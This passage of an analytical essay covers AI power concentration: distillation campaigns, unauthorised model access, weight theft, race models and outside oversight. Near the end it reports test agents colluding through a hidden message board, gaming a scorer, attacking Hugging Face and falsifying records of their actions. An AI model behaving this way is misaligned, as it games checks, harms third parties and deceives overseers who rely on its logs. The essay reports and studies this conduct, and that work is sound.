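China has rejected the American claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the accused companies dispute much of them. Moonshot denied in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's own account of Moonshot does not mention Fable.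 OpenAI was more cautious about a campaign it detected in July. It linked people at the centre of the campaign to Moonshot, but said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that it was unsure whether a single group was behind them all.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and only they can see the records of who used their models. They have also trained on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* makes this point about the American industry, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is an example. Tom's Hardware also cites a report of distillation in the other direction, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

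### How much does a copy gain?

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model learned. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and other companies used Claude to grade answers or write code. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* agrees that distillation can help a developer catch up much more quickly. But it describes the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February as very mixed, and DeepSeek's part in them as quite small.

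Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. But Anthropic could not measure them precisely, and Klein said advanced chips still matter very much. The three agencies go much further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because even a huge amount of collected data might make only a modest difference.

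An OpenAI experiment comes closer to measuring the effect. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive computer security. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a user would normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most compute OpenAI tested, and with less compute the second copy did better.

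Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore protect less than developers hope. The experiment compared the two students with each other, so it did not measure how much both gained from the answers any customer can see.

### Can developers stop it?

Both companies say they have recently made distillation much harder. Anthropic claimed in October that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In November OpenAI reported that automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request had succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO.

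The companies measured these improvements themselves, and distillers will look for new methods. Even a large reduction might leave distillers with plenty of exchanges. If Alibaba's fell by 90%, it would still have about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in Anthropic's first disclosure had together. A 99% fall would leave 1.5 million. A developer also has little control over whether its legitimate customers, or the services they use, sell their conversations to somebody else.

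Abilities can leak in two steps. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another American developer's leading model. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3 with open weights. A US government centre assessed it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If Anthropic is right about where GLM-5.3's hacking skills came from, people who could never have distilled a frontier model themselves can now download some of what was copied.

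### Getting into a model before its release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at hacking. The company gave access only to selected organisations, such as Apple and Amazon, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and one unnamed person, that a handful of people in a private online forum started using Mythos the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*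 adds that the group had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and that there was no sign of a break-in at Anthropic itself.

Unauthorised users of this kind do not need chips or technical staff, because the developer runs the model for them. But the developer can see what they have asked for and can shut them out once it notices them. This makes such access a poor basis for a lasting rival project, though a group planning a single attack might need it for only a few days.

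If the report is accurate, it also shows the risk of relying on exclusive access to keep a dangerous model safe. Giving dozens of trusted organisations access to Mythos let them defend themselves, but it also meant many more people could let an outsider in. Distillation seems to have been harder without public access. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5.

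### Stolen weights

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of one of its leading models. The closest examples are two leaks of older models. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In early 2024 the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, and the leak became known because the person responsible made it public. A government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

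Weights are also small enough to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company.

The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and proposed five levels of security. Each level should probably stop attackers of a given strength, as well as all weaker ones:

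| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | up to $1 billion |

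In 2024 they thought that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that a company would need help from a government to reach it.

Developers have said little about how secure they are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures that it expected to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. It did not claim that the measures would stop states that targeted it specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. This is close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 recommendations use RAND's scale and include level 4 for an AI that could fully automate AI research, but they are not claims to have reached those levels. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework requires stronger security for more capable models but does not use RAND's scale.

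A leading developer can therefore probably keep its weights from most criminals, who would struggle to run the model anyway. But it cannot promise to keep them from the most capable governments, which can afford the chips and could use the model immediately. If weights leak, they will probably leak first to the institutions Hibbard feared.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

One measure of how fast AI abilities spread is how long the public waits for an open-weight model as good as the best closed one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months. Epoch combines scores from many tests into a single index, then measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model matching it.

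The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open-weight models reached results similar to those of closed models on tests of hacking ability four to seven months later. This measure is narrower than Epoch's, but hacking ability could help someone seize power.

Both figures depend on which tests the researchers use. A developer can train a model to do well on popular tests, so an open-weight model may be further behind on unfamiliar work. Both figures also count only the time since researchers could first test the closed model. If a developer has already used a model internally for three months, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind.

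The lag could be short even if most of what open-weight developers know did not leak. They make discoveries themselves, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods, which American developers can use. Some companies publish weights deliberately, as OpenAI did with two smaller models in August 2025. Developers also buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from each other, so they would probably make similar progress even without distillation.

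The new protections against distillation may help to separate these causes. Suppose Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures have cut off most distillers since October. If open-weight models fall further behind over the next year, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays near four months, the other causes probably matter more. The test would be imperfect, because access to chips will also change and distillers may still be using data they collected earlier.

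### When four months is too long

A lag matters more when ability doubles faster. If ability doubles every four months, a four-month lag means the leader's AI is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lag is four doublings, so the leader's AI is 16 times as capable.

Stealing weights shortens the lag, but the thief still has to get the model running, and the leader will keep improving it in the meantime. Suppose this takes a month:

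| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage after a four-month lag | Leader's advantage a month after the weights are stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2 times |
| Half a month | 256 times | 4 times |

The first row is close to recent estimates of how fast AI is improving. At that rate, distillation and published research are enough to prevent one developer from getting very far ahead. During an intelligence explosion, the same leaks would arrive too late to prevent that. The leader might also stop selling access to its best model, which would cut off distillation when its rivals needed it most.

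A single theft would not keep a rival level with the leader for long either. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability every month. The thief spends the first month setting up and then, because it has fewer chips for research, needs two months for each doubling. Four months after the theft, the leader's AI would be 16 times as capable as the stolen version and the thief's about 2.8 times, so the leader's AI would be almost six times as capable as the thief's. To stay close, the thief would have to keep stealing each new version or have nearly as much compute as the leader.

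## Who gains when the knowledge leaks?

Hibbard's fourth premise is that breakthroughs reach wealthy organisations no matter who makes them. Spying, departing employees and distillation all give this premise some support, but leaks do not always help his argument. A leak from a small group does give the rich something they lacked. But Hibbard's third premise, that controlling a superintelligence brings power over everyone else, depends largely on monopoly, which a leak from one rich developer to another breaks.

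### What the recipient can do with a secret

After academics published public-key encryption in the 1970s, it eventually became available to anyone with an ordinary computer, including people hiding from their own government. A way of building superintelligence would spread less evenly if only a data centre could run the result:

| Who loses the secret | If a rich rival obtains it | If the public obtains it |
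|---|---|---|
| A small safety organisation loses an idea for building AI | The rival can train a large model with it straight away | Researchers can test it on small models but cannot build the strongest AI |
| A rich developer loses its methods | The rival repeats the work on its own chips and narrows the gap | Universities and smaller companies build better models, some way behind the frontier |
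| A rich developer loses its weights | The rival runs as many copies as its chips allow | People run a few copies on rented chips, and more as prices fall |

The safety organisation suffers most from a leak. Its idea was the only thing it had that Google lacked, and it never had enough compute to make full use of that idea. This part of premise 4 is correct, and Hibbard's argument against SIAI depends on it.

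Leaked weights come closest to giving everybody the finished product, but the number of copies people can run still depends on money. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. With the same weights and prices, it could run about 900 copies for each one run by a charity with a $20 million budget. If the cost of running the model then fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the charity would need three or four years to reach the number of copies Anthropic could run at the start. By then Anthropic would presumably have a much better model. The public gains sooner if a rival publishes what it has learned, as DeepSeek did with R1.

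Frequent theft might also make developers less eager to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, make a large lead harder to achieve. A developer that expects rivals to steal its next model has less to gain from rushing to build it. But the paper also acknowledges that developers might use AI to improve their security enough to stop such attacks, and that an intelligence explosion could quickly create a large lead.

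### A model of the race

A leak can also change how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

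A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. It compares two options:

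- If it undercuts the leader, it wins, and its AI works with a probability just below s − D. Its expected value is therefore just below s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Its expected value is s(1 − e).

The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses

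s = min(1, D/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a leak halves the lead, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In the examples below, the leak adds more percentage points of risk when the teams are on better terms, but the total risk is still lower:

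| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |

In the example with enmity of 0.5, the leak harms even the team that receives the secret. Its expected value falls from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because the leader still wins but takes less care. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it keeps its safety level at 0.4. The second team, now only 0.1 behind, can then win with a safety level just below 0.3. This raises its expected value from 0.2 to almost 0.3, which gives it good reason to keep the theft secret, but the chance of disaster is then about 70%.

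In this example, the leak halves the public's chance of avoiding disaster. The public gains from it only if success after a close race would be more than twice as good for them as success with one developer far ahead. Hibbard might well think it would be, since he expected a dominant owner to use AI against everyone else. The model cannot settle this, because it does not include how the winner treats people outside the race.

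A leak can also bring new teams into the race. If teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from some range, the average gap between the best two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. With more teams, the leader usually has a smaller lead and takes less care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

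### Is it safer to know how far ahead the others are?

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams. The range of capability shows how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions:

| Enmity | Range of capability | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
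|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In their model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the danger comes mainly from races in which every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will take large risks if their capabilities are close. As the range of capability grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so it becomes more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

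This result depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two rival states, the chance that the state with the better score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap))

where the gap is the difference in scores and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a gap of 0.1, the better state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice approaches the earlier formula, min(1, D/e).

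More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. In one simulation, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge was safer because a state that knew it was far behind had little reason to take risks.

They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

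Narrowing the gap does not always increase the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, found that a larger gap makes a disaster more likely when enmity is high. In that case, a leak that helped a bitter enemy catch up might reduce the danger.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A leak might therefore make the leader less careful while giving the follower less reason to take risks, although governments and companies may behave very differently from players in a simplified game.

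Nobody knows how to measure D or e for real developers, so these models predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. They also assume that precautions always slow a developer down, but a company that neglects them may lose time if its AI keeps attacking strangers. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that if the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

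### Races in which developers can respond

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they cannot slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a race that unfolds over time, in which two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other does too.

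Two rival firms will both stop by a predictable point if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival following in time, and both may continue until disaster strikes. But if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster information gives both more reason to wait for the other to stop first. A small improvement in transparency can then prevent an early stop, while a larger one would make it possible again.

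A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), considers two firms that use AI internally before releasing it. The firms can pause and resume development, and safety research advances at a steady rate slower than their top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, they avoid any risk. But a firm that hides its progress can race ahead until its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the secret lasts six months, the firm hiding its progress gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot catch up with a firm already moving at full speed.

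Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger is low, the firms will not keep to the safe pace. When it is high, they can keep to it however long the delay, and at levels in between, only if the delay is short enough. A firm may therefore benefit from promising to reveal its internal progress, perhaps by letting an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company.

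This version assumes that a model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the assumption leaves out an important danger of internal use. Including that danger would give outsiders another reason to want to know about unreleased models.

### The case for publishing

Premise 4 gave Hibbard a reason to favour openness. If the wealthy will obtain a design anyway, secrecy mainly keeps it from everyone else. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he argued that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people look for errors and encourage political cooperation.

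A 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Self-improving AGI*, includes an argument against secrecy. One user thought the public would never consent to superintelligence, and wanted its builders to pretend that their AI was only about as intelligent as a person. Another replied that secret projects have fewer people looking for mistakes, which is why cryptographers distrust unpublished systems. This user also argued that secret teams would be less likely to warn each other about dangerous lines of research. If three teams each had a different insight, each might build an AI that only seemed friendly, while an AI built with all three insights might be much safer.

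Openness would expose less corruption today than Hibbard hoped. A modern model learns its behaviour in training, so its code reveals little about whom it will obey. Researchers can learn more by testing the weights, but they may miss a hidden loyalty. An owner could also publish one model while privately using another.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separated several kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was probably good in the short and long run. Sharing code and scientific results would mostly help people in the short run, but it might later make the race so close that nobody could win while using a safety method that took time. In the model's terms, sharing reduces D. He added that people alive today might reasonably accept more risk to get AI sooner, while someone concerned mainly with future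 generations would care more about avoiding a disaster.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose spreading power. They expect knowledge of how to build advanced AI to spread quickly even if its inventors lock up the first one. They would rather strengthen a society in which many parties deal with each other voluntarily than put one designed AI in charge. For defence against microscopic weapons, they propose a network of monitors that watch each other. Its design would be open, and several countries would switch it on at the same time.

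They also recognise that people need property as well as information. If human skills lose their economic value while the economy grows very fast, the owners of capital will receive most of the gains. To address this, they suggest distributing tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. A leak cannot solve this problem, because downloading a model does not give someone ownership of a data centre.

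### The case from misuse

The main argument against openness is that some people who obtain a dangerous AI will use it to do harm. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a highly sophisticated malicious program. Once people understood how it worked, less skilled attackers reused parts they could never have created themselves. Leaked weights could help such attackers even more, because the AI could supply the skill they lack.

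The risk grows with the number of people who have the AI. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in any year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.05% a year with five holders and 63% with 10,000. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

This calculation understates the case for openness because it treats every holder alike. A frontier developer with a data centre could do far more damage than a person with a few rented chips, possibly by seizing power. Defenders can also use a published model to find and repair weaknesses. But they need time, and Peterson and colleagues doubt that governments and companies would use that time well. They write that researchers have known most of the techniques for building secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s. Yet the world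 has invested trillions of dollars in less secure systems, and after a major attack it would probably spend even more on familiar methods that do not work.

A developer or government can also share some discoveries and withhold others. *The IAEA Solution* studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports a similar exchange where most countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. If coming first brings large rewards, the paper's bargain works only when the gap between the leader and the follower is within a certain range.

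### Building it in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness would cause a dangerous race. He changed his mind, and in 2025 he explained why in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task.

He guessed that developers typically have a new AI ability for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected this gap to grow because leaders would worry about public anger, competitors and government intervention. They would also need fewer human researchers once AI could do the work, so fewer people would know about new abilities. A company can record everything its AI workers write and erase their memories, which it can't do to its human employees.

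Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy. An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected company leaders to tell the president early, because the president would then be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to shut the project down. The president would lack the expertise to judge the AI's safety and would hesitate to consult outsiders who might leak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might also tolerate a risk of losing control above 10% if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

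Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an AI that its makers wrongly believed to be safe. If they were right, they could use it to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted, for example if they feared prosecution for reckless decisions they had made.

He had also come to think that secrecy would do little to slow the race, since rivals would already be going nearly as fast as they could. China would probably learn what was happening even if Americans did not, just as Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress had not.

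His account is a forecast, and such a secret would be hard to keep. Satellites can photograph data centres, employees talk, and a company that needs tens of billions of dollars has to show investors something. But most of the building work could take place beforehand, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that automates research. People might also dismiss an employee's warning as another exaggerated claim about AI.

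Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies' internal use of AI before its release was largely ungoverned and could let a company lose control of its AI or accumulate power unnoticed. METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from developers' internal AI agents in May 2026, but such assessments depend on what the company lets the evaluators see.

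### Revealing what the owners are doing

Kokotajlo does not want developers to publish their weights. He wants the public to know what the latest models can do and how their owners make important decisions, while terrorists remain unable to run the models. Much of this information would be of little use to somebody trying to build an AI:

| What outsiders learn | Does it help a rival build the AI? | Does it help the public judge the owners? |
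|---|---|---|
| Weights and training methods | A great deal | Somewhat, if independent researchers can study them |
| What an unreleased model can do | Somewhat, because it shows what is possible | Yes |
| Why the developer thinks the model is safe | Usually only a little | Yes |
| Whose orders the model follows, and who may use it | Hardly at all | Yes, especially if they fear a seizure of power |
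| Accidents and break-ins | Usually only a little | Yes |

The second row is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed competitors that an approach worked, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing that a rival is close can make both teams careless. Fudenberg and Koh found that the same knowledge can help firms slow down together. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the developers have any agreement to keep. This risk is much lower for the last three rows.

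*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report incidents, their stocks of hardware and their models' capabilities to governments. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But reporting only to officials would leave the public uninformed, and it would not help if the government were part of the problem, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

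Kokotajlo therefore wants public reports. Once a model reached an agreed score, its developer would publish the results of its best internal models, along with an argument that they were safe. Employees could criticise that argument in public without asking permission. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the company still used internally. Outsiders would then outnumber the few dozen insiders checking the AI by hundreds to one.

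This last proposal could leak the means as well as reveal conduct. With that many users, some might distil the model or let someone else use it, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview when far fewer people had access. The developer could restrict access to its most dangerous models, but those are also the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post doubted that openness would spread power. The reader argued that power will belong to whoever sets a superintelligence's goals before it exists, whether that is the developers or a president who takes over the project. In the reader's view, if the developers tried to let everyone decide, the government would intervene, or the vote would produce a bad result because nobody has a reliable way to combine so many people's wishes.

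Disclosure alone cannot answer this objection, because people also need to get the information in time and have some way to act on it. If an AI's ability doubled every month, it would be between 8 and about 500 times as capable after the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed as it was when the secret began.

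## Can outside safety organisations and democratic law constrain the owners?

Hibbard's fifth premise is that only public pressure, acting through law, can protect everyone else from the owners of a superintelligence. The premise would be wrong if politicians and executives could be relied on to handle the danger sensibly without that pressure.

### Would the people in charge handle it well anyway?

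In 2013, while running MIRI, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* and gave four reasons to worry. Clever people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had once thought AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

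Muehlhauser also set out an argument for hope, using a structure he credited to Carl Shulman. Progress in speech, vision and games had mostly been smooth, so AI would probably give visible warnings. Leaders had responded to warnings about asteroids, and they would have more self-interested reasons to be cautious about AI than about climate change. They could find good advisers by simple rules, such as listening to Nobel prize winners, and early AI could help with the remaining safety problems. Muehlhauser was not persuaded. He put the chance of no visible warning above 10%, and he thought elites often failed to act even when they had plenty of warning. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" to the question of whether elites would handle AI well.

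In the follow-up, which collected other people's opinions, Salamon was fairly hopeful because everyone shared an interest in avoiding disaster. She said nobody would benefit from an AI that kills everyone, whereas someone would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and conquered the world.

The economist James Miller thought the prospect of extinction could make investors more reckless. He imagined a $1 bet on a racehorse that has a 10% chance of winning and pays $5 if it does. The bet returns 50 cents on average, so it is normally a bad one. But if the world ends whenever the horse loses, the bettor has $5 in every future where money is still useful. Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme, and they do leave out the bettor's wish to stay alive, which is a good reason not to make the bet.

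Salamon's argument applies only to the technical risk. If the AI obeys its owners, somebody does profit, as in her German example. Elites could therefore be very good at preventing accidents and still capture the AI.

There have been visible warnings since 2013, which supports the hopeful argument in one respect. An investigator of the attack on Hugging Face called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but feared it might be the last. Developers responded with pauses. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* expected substantial regulation by default and advised campaigners to concentrate on making it well targeted.

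However, public opinion has not turned into law by itself. *Have we already lost?* reports that Americans are very sceptical of AI, mainly because of concerns about jobs and electricity, and that they broadly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### Hibbard's regulator

Hibbard never expected elites to act without pressure, and in May 2003 he answered several objections to his plan for a regulator. Critics said officials could not understand the designs. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that the designers would have to satisfy the regulators that a design was safe, as with any dangerous technology. Critics also feared that rules would slow honest projects and let a dishonest one win. He answered that a dishonest project would be slowed more, because it would have to hide its computers,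 staff and use of networks.

His first answer is good, because a regulator does not need to be cleverer than the builders if the builders have to prove their case. The second is partly right. A secret project could hardly hide a data centre the size of New Carlisle, but the owner of a known data centre can hide what it is used for.

Hibbard also imagined the American government running its own project for safe AI, with a budget on the scale of its defence spending, then $400 billion a year. This would solve the problem of a small group being outspent, but it would also give one of the institutions he feared control of the strongest AI.

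### How a small organisation can have influence

No safety organisation has a budget like that, but some have skills that developers and legislators need. The best example is the non-profit METR, which developers have gradually given more access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but seemed to have no special access for some time afterwards. By 2025 it was getting one to three weeks with some new models, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

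In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information about how they used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small operation outside their developers' control but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR published this good warning in May, but it did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face less than eight weeks later.

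Small groups can also help write laws. Encode, which a high-school student founded in 2020, was one of three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, the California law that followed the failed SB 1047. Legislators have few staff who understand AI, so a group with a workable draft can have influence out of proportion to its budget.

Employees can have influence too. In 2024 Kokotajlo gave up his right to keep OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His refusal changed the rules for hundreds of people, but only because journalists reported on these agreements. OpenAI then said it would not enforce them or take back former employees' shares.

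Hibbard wanted a mass movement, and a small one now exists. Protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" demonstration in 2026, and the campaign group PauseAI wants governments to halt the most dangerous work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a split between safety insiders and ordinary opponents of AI that widened after a violent attack, which PauseAI condemned. The two groups want different things. An opponent worried about jobs might be satisfied with compensation, which would not prevent a coup.

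A workers' movement would also lose its leverage if AI did the workers' jobs, so Hibbard's remedy has to be in place before the danger is fully visible.

### METR investigates the attack on Hugging Face

METR's most important test came after the July attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days inside OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

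The attack began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data to prove it has succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software.

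About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained dishonestly. Hundreds began looking for a way to fool it, and about 700 eventually attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

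Some agents also learned to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the records METR studied contained at least one faked result, though all the fakes it found were small experiments. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to constrain AI by inspecting such records.

### What OpenAI let METR see

The investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted records, including the agents' private reasoning, though most were missing a little of what the agent had done. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. At first they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Their objection that this selection was incomplete led OpenAI to invite them back and supply a much larger set.

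They still could not use the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using it. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. Its agents had been using similar message boards in training since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreed scope excluded both. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to improve them.

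OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR could state whether the removals mattered, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

It needed that access because nobody could have read all the evidence. Many of the 1,300 records contained more than 750,000 words. Even if each had contained only that many, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The agents made mistakes and tended to describe the attackers too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

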